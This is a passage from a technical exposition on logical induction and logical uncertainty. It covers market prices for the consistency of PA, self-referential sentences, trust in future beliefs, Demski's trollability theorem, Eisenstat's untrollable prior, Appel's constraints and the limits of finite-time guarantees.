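Suppose C is 1/1,000. Then P∞ assigns any string of data, however long, at least a thousandth of the probability that M does. If we score each by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, P∞'s total score is at most about 10 bits lower than M's, even over a billion flips. M in turn dominates every computable rule that assigns probabilities to strings, including the rule that each flip comes up heads with probability 0.3. If a coin follows that rule, then with probability 1 the limiting prices for heads on the next flip, conditioned on the flips so far, will approach 0.3.

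M does not dominate P∞. We can write axioms that require the bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to describe a completion of PA. Bit i must be true whenever PA proves the ith sentence, and the bits must obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can list these axioms, so P∞ assigns a positive probability to all of them being true together. M assigns this probability zero, because a program that guesses at random has probability zero of printing a completion.

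For the same reason, we can't get a logical inductor by conditioning M on more and more theorems of PA. Their joint probability under M approaches zero, and nothing guarantees that the conditional probabilities remain sensible.

### The consistency of PA

For any computable function f, let Sₙ be the sentence "no PA proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Sₙ on day n approaches 1. The function f can grow much faster than the Ackermann function.

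This follows from provability induction. If PA is consistent, a program that checks every text of up to f(n) symbols will find no contradiction. PA can reproduce this finite check, so it proves every Sₙ. The sentences are also quick to write down, because they contain the definition of f and the number n but not the value of f(n).

The limiting price of Con(PA) is nevertheless below 1, because PA doesn't prove Con(PA). If PA doesn't refute it either, the limiting price is also above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the price need not be very high.

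These results are compatible because P∞ is a mixture of completions. Every completion of PA contains all the sentences Sₙ, but some completions also contain "some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1". In a structure where all the sentences of such a completion are true, the number that encodes the supposed proof is nonstandard, meaning that it is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. No theorem of PA excludes such numbers, so the worlds where Con(PA) is false remain plausible forever.

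A trader that buys Con(PA) at 60 cents every day does not exploit the market, because its possible losses in worlds where Con(PA) is false have no limit. If the price approached a dollar, a trader that sells Con(PA) would exploit the market, even though it would be betting on a falsehood if PA is consistent.

The limiting prices therefore violate the Gaifman condition. All instances of Con(PA) have a limiting price of 1, and so do their finite conjunctions, but Con(PA) itself does not. The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that no computable market with coherent limiting prices could avoid this for every true universal sentence. A reasoner who wants to be sure of Con(PA) in particular can condition on it. This gives her a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA), but that theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the sentence stating that PA + Con(PA) is consistent has a limiting price below 1.

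The sentences Sₙ are arguably only about programs that search for contradictions, rather than about the consistency of PA itself. Garrabrant and colleagues agree, and they prove similar results for programs in general. If a program can quickly list other programs that all stop, the price of "the nth program stops" on day n approaches 1, even if the listed programs take far too long to run. If PA proves that none of the listed programs stops, this price approaches 0.

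The remaining case is a program that never stops although PA can't prove this, such as a search for a contradiction in PA. The limiting price of "the program stops" is positive, but for every computable f, the price on day n of "the program stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0. The reasoner can't rule out that the program will stop, but she learns not to expect it within any time bound she can compute.

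### Stronger and inconsistent theories

A logical inductor over PA can also assign high probability to the claim that a theory stronger than PA has no contradiction within a given proof length. Let T be any consistent theory with listable axioms, such as ZFC if it is consistent. For every computable f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in T has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. The earlier proof still works because PA can reproduce a finite check of proofs in T, just as it can for proofs in PA.

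Con(ZFC), the full statement that ZFC is consistent, has a limiting price below 1. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent then PA is too, so the limiting price of Con(ZFC) can't be higher than that of Con(PA).

These results are easy to achieve on their own. A reasoner could assume that every theory is consistent until she finds a contradiction. She would be right about the consistent theories and would eventually reject each inconsistent one, but perhaps only after a very long time. A logical inductor can learn to doubt inconsistent theories before finding their contradictions. If a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is consistent" on day n approaches 0, however long the shortest contradictions are.

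For example, take the program prg, which runs for a very long time and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "prg(n) is 3". Every Tₙ is inconsistent, but deriving the contradiction directly requires running prg(n). The market still learns to assign low probability to the consistency of Tₙ by day n, because PA proves each statement "Tₙ is inconsistent" and these statements are easy to write down.

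The guarantee applies only to lists in which every theory is inconsistent. If a list also includes consistent theories, and no quick method can tell the two kinds apart, the reasoner may have to rely on how often theories in the list are inconsistent. For a computable f, PA proves or disproves each sentence of the form "the nth theory has a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols", so the theorem on pseudorandom sequences can apply to these sentences.

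### If the reasoner's own theory is inconsistent

All these results assume that the reasoner's own theory is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, no plausible worlds remain from some day on, and every market counts as a logical inductor. The criterion then no longer guarantees convergence, coherence or learning. It also guarantees nothing about the days before the contradiction appears, since the theorems only describe what happens as n grows without limit.

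For those earlier days, the market maker and trading firm construction still limits how much each trader can win, because the proof of that limit does not assume that PA is consistent.

A theory can also be consistent but false. If PA is consistent, then so is PA with the additional axiom "PA is inconsistent", by Gödel's second theorem. A logical inductor over this theory has all the properties proved so far. The probability it assigns to "PA is inconsistent" approaches 1, because that is an axiom. Yet for every computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "no PA proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" also approaches 1. No trader can profit from this combination of beliefs, because the theory never refutes it.

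### Beliefs about current prices

PA can describe every program, including the one that computes the market's prices. The market therefore has prices for sentences about its own prices, such as "X costs between 60 and 80 cents on day n".

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price sentences about its own prices correctly on the day they refer to. Suppose a program can quickly list sentences X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and let Iₙ be the sentence "The price of Xₙ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". For large n, if the price of Xₙ on day n is inside this range by more than a small margin, the price of Iₙ that day is close to $1. If it is outside the range by more than the margin, the price of Iₙ is close to $0. The margin can shrink to zero as n grows.

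A trader can enforce this because its orders may depend on that day's prices. If Xₙ costs 70 cents and Iₙ costs 50 cents, the trader buys Iₙ and waits for the deductive process to reproduce the market's calculation for day n. The theorem needs the margin because the trader's order must change continuously as the price of Xₙ crosses 60 cents, so it can't be correct on both sides of that price.

To express what a reasoner expects a price to be, we need average values. Let V be a quantity that PA proves to have exactly one value, which lies between 0 and 1. Tomorrow's price of X is an example. The expected value Eₙ(V) on day n is the average price of the n sentences

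"V > 0", "V > 1/n", "V > 2/n", …, "V > (n − 1)/n".

On day 4, for instance, these sentences might cost 100, 80, 40 and 20 cents, which gives an expected value of 0.6. This average of the prices always stays between 0 and 1. A more obvious method, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and weighting each by the probability that V lies in it, could give a result above 1, because several intervals might have a high probability before the prices reflect that V has only one value.

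With this definition, the expected value on day n of "the price of Xₙ on day n" gets arbitrarily close to the actual price as n grows.

### Sentences about their own price

The sentence Uₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Similar sentences exist for every rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their prices on day n approach p as n grows.

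Suppose the threshold is 80 cents and the price on day n is below 75 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence is true on each of those days. A trader buys when the price is below 75 cents, reduces its order to zero at 78 cents, and waits for each sentence to be settled before spending the same money again. Every share it buys pays a dollar, so it gains at least 22 cents per share and exploits the market. If the price is above 85 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences are false on those days, and a trader that sells profits. The price must therefore approach 80 cents.

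The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can reliably tell which side it is on. The unbiasedness theorem implies that the share of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. After day n, anyone with enough time can run the market's program and check whether the day-n price was below 80 cents. The price of the sentence then moves to $0 or $1.

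Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a situation in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80%". If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to think it false, and vice versa. The only stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you can't predict which side of 80% the scanner will show.

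### Trust in future prices

A Bayesian who expects to learn something tomorrow can't expect it to shift her beliefs in a particular direction. Her probability today is the average of her possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A logical inductor has a similar property, although its prices also change as it calculates further.

Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can work out in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the difference between the two sides of

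Pₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("the price of Xₙ on day f(n)")

approaches zero. For example, suppose Xₙ costs 30 cents today, but the expected price on day f(n) is 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of Xₙ for 30 cents and sell, for 50 cents, a bundle of shares that will be worth approximately the price of Xₙ on day f(n). On that day it sells its share of Xₙ for exactly this price, which covers what it owes on the bundle. It keeps about 20 cents, whatever the price turns out to be. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market.

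The reasoner also trusts her future beliefs about a sentence more than her current ones. Roughly, if she supposes that she will later give X a probability above p, she gives X a probability of at least about p now:

P_now(X | P_later(X) > p) ≳ p.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "P_later(X) > p" with a gradual switch. Let s be 0 if the price of Xₙ on day f(n) is at most p, let it be 1 if that price is at least p + δ, and let it rise steadily in between. The width δ is positive and may shrink as n grows. Let t be 1 if Xₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

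Eₙ(t × s) ≳ p × Eₙ(s),

where ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right side only by an amount that approaches zero.

This follows from a more general version of the result about expected future prices, in which Eₙ(t × s) is approximately Eₙ(v × s), where v is the price of Xₙ on day f(n). Whenever s is above 0, v is greater than p. So v × s is always at least p × s, and the same is true of their expected values.

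Suppose p is 95%, and the reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that she will later be more than 95% sure of X. If we ignore the narrow range where the switch is between 0 and 1, Eₙ(s) is 0.2. She must then give a probability of at least about 0.19 to becoming that sure of X and X being true. Dividing by 0.2 shows that her probability for X, given that she will become that sure of it, is at least about 95%, even if she currently thinks X is unlikely. The theorem is of little use if she thinks she is very unlikely to become that sure, because the error in the inequality may then be larger than both of its sides.

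The theorem would be false if it used a sharp condition instead of a gradual switch. Let Xₙ be the sentence "my price on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, Xₙ is false. A reasoner who supposes that she will give Xₙ a probability of at least 1/2 should therefore give it a probability near 0 now, under that supposition, and a logical inductor's prices behave this way. The gradual switch can't separate a price of exactly 50 cents from one slightly lower, so in this case the theorem requires only a probability of about 1/2.

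### Trust in the limit

These results cover every later day that a program can work out, but not the limiting prices, which no program can compute. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some logical inductor over PA has both of the following properties for every sentence X:

- PA proves that the limiting price of X exists.
- The expected value of this limiting price on day n gets arbitrarily close to the price of X on day n.

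He shows that the second property can fail because of the reasoner's doubts about Con(PA). The counterexample is the usual construction with an added rule that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process produces a contradiction. If PA is consistent, this rule never applies, but it allows PA to prove that the limiting prices exist, since they exist whether or not a contradiction turns up.

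The price of "0 = 0" approaches 1. PA proves that the limit of this price is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, so the reasoner's expectation of the limit approaches P∞(Con(PA)), which is below 1. For example, if the limiting price of Con(PA) is 70 cents, the reasoner is almost certain that 0 = 0, yet she expects the price of "0 = 0" to end up at 70 cents on average.

In the comments, a reader argues that this doubt makes no difference when a program can compute the day f(n), since a reasoner who conditions on Con(PA) still expects the price of X on that day to be approximately today's price. The same reader tried to construct a market with both properties, using a deductive process that switches to a different, consistent theory if PA turns out to be inconsistent. The proof assumed that for all but finitely many days n, PA can prove that the price on day n is close to its limit, but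 the reader later marked this step as false.

Garrabrant suggests starting from a different deductive process, modelled on Demski's prior, that accepts a sentence only if it is propositionally consistent with every sentence already accepted. PA could then prove that the market is a logical inductor over some consistent set of sentences, but not that this set is PA.

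## Random completion with only a propositional check

The prices of a logical inductor change from day to day, but not by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a single prior and conditions on each theorem as its proof arrives. If her prior is computable, whoever chooses the order of the proofs can push her beliefs up or down almost at will, without telling her anything false. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which he had posted by May 2016, Demski calls such a reasoner trollable and the person who chooses the proofs a troll.

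### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Suppose PA proves C, but the reasoner hasn't seen the proof. She gives C probability 1/2, independently of another sentence S, which has probability p. The troll shows her a proof of "if S then C", which PA can prove because it proves C. This rules out the case where S is true and C is false, which had probability p/2. The remaining cases have a total probability of 1 − p/2, so the probability of S goes from p to

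(p/2) / (1 − p/2) = p/(2 − p).

If p was 1/2, it is now 1/3. The troll can continue with other theorems that the reasoner gives probability 1/2, independently of S and of each other. The probability of S then falls to 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on. Each step halves the odds of S, so after ten steps its probability is 1/1,025. Theorems of the form "if not S then C" double the odds, so the troll can use them to raise the probability of S again.

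Demski gives the axiom of choice as a real example. It implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

The troll has to keep the reasoner from learning C. Once she learns it, "if S then C" gives her no further information, and S returns to its original probability. More generally, once she has conditioned on a finite set of theorems, the order in which she learned them doesn't matter. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* suggests averaging each fact's effect over all the orders in which one could have learned the facts. If p is 1/2, "if S then C" lowers the probability of S by 1/6 when it comes before C and has no effect when it comes after, so its average effect is −1/12. The average effect of C is +1/12. This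 divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't protect a reasoner who never sees C from the troll.

### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

Garrabrant proved that this works against every reasoner whose probabilities obey propositional logic, are computable, and are never 0 for a theorem. For any sentence S with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some theorem t has a probability of at most 1/2 given S. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given S, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. Comparing these probabilities with 1/2 would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no algorithm can do. (If a program can only approximate the probabilities, the same argument works with 2/3 in place of 1/2.)

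Conditioning on "if S then t" therefore at least halves the odds of S. The new probabilities are still computable, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. The troll can also do this to sentences that PA will eventually prove or refute, so the reasoner may be almost certain of a falsehood until it sees the refutation.

Demski's own theorem concerns a reasoner who conditions on "PA proves t" rather than on t itself, and who accepts that whatever PA proves is true. He favoured such updates because he thought her earlier self would endorse them. Let Q be the sentence "PA does not refute S", and suppose she is unsure whether Q is true. If Q is false, PA proves "if S then t" for every t. If Q is true, PA cannot prove both "if S then t" and "if S then not t". So, by the same reasoning as before, there is a theorem t such that, given Q, she gives "PA proves 'if S then t'" a probability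 of at most 1/2. Learning that PA proves "if S then t" therefore at least halves the odds of Q. Since S implies Q, S is never more probable than Q, so the troll can push the probability of S arbitrarily low by repeating this. (One inequality in Demski's published proof points the wrong way, but this more direct argument gives the same result.) For some sentences, the troll can keep driving the probability towards 0 and then towards 1 forever.

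Demski had hoped that a reasoner with more computing power than the troll might be safe. In a follow-up from May 2016, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, he argues that a very simple troll is enough. It lists all theorems of PA as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and proves "if S then t₁", "if S then t₂" and so on. The argument is simplest for a reasoner who conditions on the theorems themselves. After n proofs, her odds for S are

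P(S and t₁ and … and tₙ) / P(not S).

As n grows, the numerator approaches the probability that S and all theorems of PA are true. This probability must be 0. If it were positive, a program that flipped coins to draw sets of beliefs according to P would have a positive chance of producing a completion of PA. No coin-flipping program has such a chance, so the odds of S approach 0.

Even a reasoner who can predict which proof comes next has this problem, because the argument covers every computable prior, including those designed to predict sequences. She can protect herself by proving the theorems before the troll does, as long as the troll doesn't influence the order of her search. But Demski is less worried about actual trolls than about the reasoner's own proof search, which might happen to find theorems in a misleading order.

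### Eisenstat's prior

Someone at MIRI told Demski that the reasoner was ignoring how her evidence had been selected. If you want to estimate the share of red balls in a ball pit, it matters whether the person showing you the balls picks them at random. Demski hadn't found a good way to model this for proofs. Sam Eisenstat later found one, and Demski published Eisenstat's solution in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

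The solution reuses the sampling process of Demski's original prior, in which each draw produces a sentence X with fixed positive probability μ(X). The process now starts with an empty list and discards a drawn sentence only if it is propositionally inconsistent with the sentences already on the list. A sentence's prior probability is still the chance that it ever enters the list.

Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as a model of the order in which theorems arrive. When the nth theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on that theorem being the nth sentence on the list.

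Suppose n theorems have arrived, and S is propositionally consistent with them. The process draws S next with a chance of at least μ(S), since discarding inconsistent draws only raises this chance, so the probability of S is at least μ(S). Similarly, if "not S" is consistent with the theorems, the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not S). No order of proofs can move the probability of S outside this range until the theorems propositionally prove or refute S.

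If the reasoner conditioned only on "if S then t" being somewhere on the list, Garrabrant's proof would apply and she would be trollable. The sentence's position matters because, in Eisenstat's model, the process may add it before deciding whether S is true. So, unlike in ordinary conditioning, the truth of S doesn't make this addition less likely. The sentence affects S only through later draws, because the process will have to reject S if it accepts "not t" first.

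To compare the two methods, suppose S, "not S", four theorems C₁ to C₄ and their negations each have probability 1/12 under μ, and ignore the effect of all other sentences. Once "if S then C₁" has arrived, the next relevant draw is equally likely to be S, "not S", C₁ or "not C₁". S wins immediately in one case out of four. If C₁ comes first, S is left with an even chance. The other two draws rule S out. The probability of S is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Similar calculations for further implications give the following probabilities of S:

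| Implications shown | Ordinary conditioning | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
| 2 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 7/24 ≈ 0.29 |
| 3 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 15/64 ≈ 0.23 |
| 4 | 1/17 ≈ 0.06 | 31/160 ≈ 0.19 |

The probability of S never falls below 1/12. The last column would also approach 0 if the troll had an endless supply of theorems as likely to be drawn as S, but the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most twelve sentences can have probability 1/12. After that the troll has to use rarer theorems, and the process will probably settle S before it draws any of those or their negations.

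### Convergence under any order of proofs

A program can compute Eisenstat's prior to any desired accuracy and can work out in advance how long this will take. Until S is settled, each new sentence on the list is S or "not S" with probability at least μ(S) + μ(not S). If this sum is 1/100, the chance that S is still unsettled after 1,000 sentences is less than 1 in 20,000. Demski's original prior has no computable bound of this kind.

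The reasoner's beliefs also converge, even for sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. A comment under Demski's post gives a short version of the main step. Let ε be the largest change we will tolerate.

1. Choose a finite set F of sentences, including S, whose total probability under μ is more than 1 − ε × μ(S)/2.
2. Each draw from μ produces S with probability μ(S), and a sentence outside F with a probability below ε × μ(S)/2. The chance that a sentence outside F comes up before S is therefore less than ε/2.
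3. When S comes up, the process either accepts it or has already ruled it out. So with a probability above 1 − ε/2, the sentences in F settle S without any help from outside.
4. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in F. After some day, the arriving theorems don't rule out any more of them.
5. From that day on, new theorems can affect S only through sentences outside F, so they change its probability by less than ε.

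The limit depends only on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order. If all theorems of PA arrive, the process can eventually accept exactly the sentences that are consistent with PA and with the sentences already drawn. So the limiting probabilities are those of Demski's original prior with μ as its grammar. The approximation to that prior has the same limit, but Eisenstat's reasoner reaches it using only Bayes' rule.

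A logical inductor's prices also converge whatever the order of the proofs. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require an independent sentence to have the same limiting price under different orders, so Eisenstat's prior guarantees more in this respect.

The result gives less protection before convergence than one might like. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the hand-drawn presentation of the result that Demski posted in March 2018, pointed out that the lower bound μ(S) is tiny for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1/100 or more under μ, so the bounds allow a troll to move the probability of almost any other sentence between 1% and 99% before it converges. The commenter found it especially unnatural that the bounds protect some instances of a general pattern much better than others that are essentially the same.

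### What the reasoner does not learn

Another commenter called Eisenstat's method "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner always assumes that the next sentence comes from the same distribution μ. If a troll shows her only implications from S, she doesn't conclude that more of them are coming. She also never stops expecting every sentence or its negation to arrive eventually, even though Con(PA) and its negation will never arrive if PA proves neither.

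For the same reason, she learns little from examples. Suppose S is a generalisation and C₁ to C₄ are its instances. Learning that S implies them lowers its probability from 1/2 to 31/160. Learning that all four are true brings it back to 1/2, but no higher. Even a thousand true instances don't make the next one more likely, unless a theorem connects them.

Eisenstat's prior lacks the main learning guarantees of logical induction, such as provability induction. Even if a program quickly lists a sequence of theorems, Eisenstat's reasoner may keep the probability of each theorem near 1/2 until that theorem arrives or follows propositionally from others that have arrived. The reasoner's probabilities respect every propositional relation between sentences immediately, whereas a logical inductor has to learn these relations.

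Her model also conflicts with a common view of mathematical evidence. Many computer scientists doubt that P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, partly because it has many surprising consequences and would be false if any of them were false. On this view, the consequences of the axioms are fixed before anyone proves them, and each new surprising consequence adds to the doubt. With Eisenstat's prior, such discoveries have a limited combined effect, however many there are.

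Learning how the theorems are selected would help the reasoner, but she can't fully learn this with a computable prior. Suppose she is certain that every announced sentence is true, and she becomes 90% sure that the announcements come from a program that lists exactly the theorems of PA. Under this hypothesis, every theorem will eventually be announced, so she must give each theorem of PA a probability of at least 90% and each refutable sentence at most 10%. These probabilities would solve the consistent guessing problem, so no program can compute them.

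### Appel's constraints

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018), Appel tried to add learning to Eisenstat's prior. Appel argues that the obvious method, drawing programs that print lists of theorems as the modified version of Demski's prior does, would remove the time bound. A program that has not yet printed S may still print it after any length of time, so we could no longer say in advance how long it takes to estimate the probability of S.

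He therefore gives up positive probability for infinite lists of sentences. He draws programs that read a finite list and accept or reject it within a fixed time limit, and calls them constraints. One such program might check propositional consistency. Another might express trust in a program T by rejecting every list that contains both "T prints X" and "not X". Each round of the process works as follows:

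1. Draw a program. Add it to the pool if it keeps to the time limit and accepts the list at every stage so far.
2. Draw a sentence X, and test every program in the pool on the list extended by X and on the list extended by "not X".
3. Remove every program that runs out of time or rejects both extensions.
4. If some of the remaining programs accept only X and others accept only "not X", choose between the two at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side. Remove the programs on the losing side.

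The process uses weights because a large pool will usually contain programs that agree with the whole history but disagree about the next sentence. If a fair coin decided every such case, the process would get half of them wrong forever. With weights, a constraint that all theorems obey stays in the pool, while each program that contradicts it on a theorem drops out. The reasoner should therefore come to rely on the true constraints. She could also be uncertain about long propositional formulas that she hasn't had time to check, which Eisenstat's prior doesn't allow.

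Appel describes his arguments for these properties as "handwaving", and in an update he reported that a constraint can reach a dead end. One example is the constraint that a list may not contain X together with a set of sentences and an implication from those sentences to "not X". If the list contains a, b, "if a then not X" and "if b then X", the constraint allows each of these sentences but then rules out both X and "not X", so step 3 removes the constraint. A reasoner who looks far enough ahead is almost sure that this will eventually happen, so she may learn that the constraint has always held and still expect it to fail. Appel suggested stopping the process at a dead end and rescaling the probabilities of X and "not X" so that they add up to 1. He stated that a program could still approximate the result in a known time, but left the proof for later.

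### A market with a filtered list of proofs

To build a logical inductor that trusts its limiting prices, Garrabrant suggested using the same check to filter the theorems that the deductive process lists. If PA is consistent, the filter never rejects a theorem, so the market sets the same prices as it would without the filter and keeps all the learning guarantees of logical induction. Neither Eisenstat's prior nor Appel's is known to have these guarantees.

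The filter removes Garrabrant's counterexample, in which doubts about Con(PA) become doubts about the limiting price of "0 = 0". PA can prove by induction that the filtered list is propositionally consistent on every day, so it can also prove that the price of every accepted sentence approaches a dollar. PA can check that the filter accepts "0 = 0" on a particular day, so the reasoner learns to expect the right limit. The same holds for each other theorem individually, but PA can't prove that the filter accepts all theorems, because that would prove Con(PA). The argument doesn't cover independent sentences, and Garrabrant offered the filter only as a good starting point.

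A commenter on his post had tried a simpler rule that freezes all prices when a contradiction appears. If PA were inconsistent, the limiting price would be the price on a particular later day. But the theorems on trust in future prices apply only to days that a program can compute, and PA can't prove that a search for the day of the contradiction ever stops.

### The test sentences

Suppose A, "not A", B and "not B" are equally likely draws. Eisenstat's prior gives A and B probability 1/2 each until the axiom "A or B" arrives, and 5/8 each afterwards. Demski's original prior also gives 5/8 each when it starts from the axiom. A reasoner who began with independent probabilities of 1/2 and conditioned on "A or B" in the ordinary way would reach 2/3 for each.

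Each candidate for a very late digit of π gets probability 1/10 if, as in the approximation to Demski's prior, the reasoner has learned that exactly one candidate is correct and μ doesn't favour any digit. This value comes from the symmetry of μ rather than from experience with digits. If 30% of the earlier digits in some unpredictable sequence had been 7s, the reasoner would still give the next digit being a 7 a probability of 1/10, while a logical inductor would learn to assign 30%. The lower bound on the reasoner's beliefs is of little use here. With a grammar where every extra symbol makes a sentence ten times rarer, a 30-symbol claim is only guaranteed a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

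The probability of Con(PA) stays strictly between 0 and 1 and approaches its value under Demski's original prior. If PA can't refute Con(PA), Appel's pool can permanently contain both programs that reject Con(PA) and programs that reject its negation, because no theorem rules out either group. The weights of these programs determine how likely the process is to accept Con(PA). Garrabrant's filter doesn't change the limiting price of Con(PA), which stays below a dollar.

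## What can be guaranteed at a finite time

Eisenstat's prior puts a weak limit on how far a troll can move a reasoner's beliefs on any given day. The main theorems about logical inductors contain no such limit. They describe what prices approach over time, so a reasoner who has to bet today may wonder what they imply about today's prices.

### Ruined days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. A logical inductor would remain one even if we set every price to 0, including the price of "0 = 0", on the 23rd day or on each of the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. We therefore cannot tell from a finite record of prices whether a market is a logical inductor.

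To prove this, suppose that a trader exploits the original market and that the two markets agree from day N on. To exploit the changed market, we build a new trader that places the same orders as the old one. The old trader's orders can depend on early prices. For example, it may buy as many shares of X every day as the price of X on day 1. If we copied its formulas, a different price on day 1 would change all the later orders, so we write the original early prices into the new trader's program as constants. There are only finitely many of them, so the program still runs in polynomial time. The two traders' net worths can differ only because of trades made before day N, by at most a dollar for each share traded. A fixed difference can't turn unlimited gains into limited ones, so the new trader exploits the changed market. The same argument works in the other direction.

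Garrabrant and colleagues also use the theorem to prove that a reasoner can condition on a new axiom. They first raise the axiom's price to 1 on the finitely many days when it is too close to 0 to divide by.

The logical induction criterion rules out setting every price to 0 on infinitely many days. If this happened on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, a trader could get a free share of "0 = 0" on each of those days and gain a dollar each time. Errors of any fixed size in the price of "0 = 0" must therefore stop eventually, but the criterion puts no limit on how long that takes.

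### Why no program can compute the rate

One might hope to calculate the date for a particular market. Suppose a program f takes a sentence X and a margin ε, and returns a day after which the price of X stays above 1 − ε if PA proves X. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no logical inductor over PA has such a program. If it did, we could decide whether PA proves X by running two searches side by side:

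1. Look for a proof of X. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Look for whole numbers b and n such that n is later than f(X, 1/b) and the price of X on day n is at most 1 − 1/b. If such a pair turns up, answer "not provable".

If PA proves X, the search for a proof succeeds and, because f is correct, the search for a pair never does. If PA doesn't prove X, the limiting price of X is below $1, so a suitable pair exists. For instance, if the price of Con(PA) settles at 70 cents, then b = 4 works, since the price eventually stays below 75 cents. Running both searches would therefore decide provability in PA, which no algorithm can do.

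The same obstacle affects timely learning. Given a program that lists theorems, a logical inductor eventually prices them correctly before their proofs arrive, but we can't in general compute the day by which it has learned the pattern. If PA proves X, then a program that prints X over and over lists theorems. If we could compute that day from any program that lists theorems, we could apply the method to this program and use the answer as f.

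The proof assumes that f returns a number for every sentence, whether PA proves it or not. Once a proof has arrived, the standard construction does give a computable limit on the number of bad days. Let trader number k on the trading firm's list wait until it finds X among the proved sentences. After that, it buys one share on every day when X costs 95 cents or less, and reduces its order to zero between 95 and 97 cents. It cannot lose, so a budget of one dollar is enough, and the limit on traders' winnings keeps its net worth below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. It gains at least 5 cents on each bad day. From the day it finds the proof (or day k, if that is later), there are therefore fewer than

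120 × 2ᵏ

days on which X costs 95 cents or less. For k = 20 this is about 126 million. Even then we don't know when the last bad day comes, since they may be far apart.

Most traders come much later than place 20. If the firm lists programs in order of length, a 40-bit program comes at around place 2⁴⁰ or later, and the limit, in days, then has more than 300 billion digits. The limit is this large partly because the weights are 2⁻ᵏ. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) also add up to 1, and with them the limit would be 120 × k(k + 1), or about 10²⁶ days for the same trader.

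Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than efficiency. They give no running time for their algorithm, because that depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker tries prices. They expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to converge, and leave its exact form as an open problem. They also suggest an experiment that would take a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, then find approximately stable prices by standard numerical methods. Such a program might learn logical patterns well, but the theorems don't establish whether it would.

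### Algorithms that work for every deductive process

A defender of logical induction can reply that the interesting object is an algorithm that satisfies the criterion for any deductive process, not a single list of prices. The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues is such an algorithm, since it takes the deductive process as an input.

A market can fail the logical induction criterion by pricing sentences correctly too early. Suppose a process lists the basic sentence bₙ on day n, and the market prices every bᵢ at a dollar and every "not bᵢ" at zero from the start. On each day n, a trader takes one free share of "not b₂ₙ". By day n, about half of its shares concern sentences that the process has not yet listed, and in some plausible world all of those shares pay. The trader's plausible net worth therefore grows without limit while it risks nothing, so it exploits the market even though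 none of its shares will ever pay.

The criterion rejects perfect prices, which seems perverse to someone who cares only about this one process, but a universal algorithm can't know on day n that b₂ₙ is coming. If the process listed the negations of the even-numbered sentences instead, the trader would collect a dollar on every share. The algorithm has to build its confidence from the record, and the criterion prevents it from doing so too quickly. If the prices of "not b₂ₙ" on day n had a finite sum, the trader could buy all the shares for a limited amount and exploit the market. This rules out prices that fall like 1/n², but this particular trader can't exploit prices that fall like 1/n.

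However, the reply does not answer the finite-time objection. We can alter a universal algorithm so that it sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day, whatever the process. This changes only one day for each process, so the altered algorithm is still universal.

Universality makes early accuracy harder to guarantee. In the standard construction, the prices on day n depend only on the theorems listed by then. Suppose none of these theorems mention a certain 100 basic sentences. Another process could list the same theorems up to day n, then list the negation of each of the 100 sentences priced at 50 cents or more and list the rest as theorems. All 100 prices would then be wrong by at least 50 cents. The same problem affects any method that sees only the lists, so a guarantee that covers every process from the first day cannot be about accuracy. The limit on traders' winnings can be guaranteed in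 this way, because it compares the market with a given competitor and holds however the process continues.

### Coherence in small groups

Another way to get a guarantee for today is to ask for less than full coherence. Suppose a reasoner has prices for a finite number of claims. A bet buys or sells fractions of shares in them, with a total of one share. If it holds xᵢ shares of claim i (a negative number means a sale), and the claim costs qᵢ, its guaranteed profit is the smallest value of

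Σ xᵢ × (wᵢ − qᵢ)

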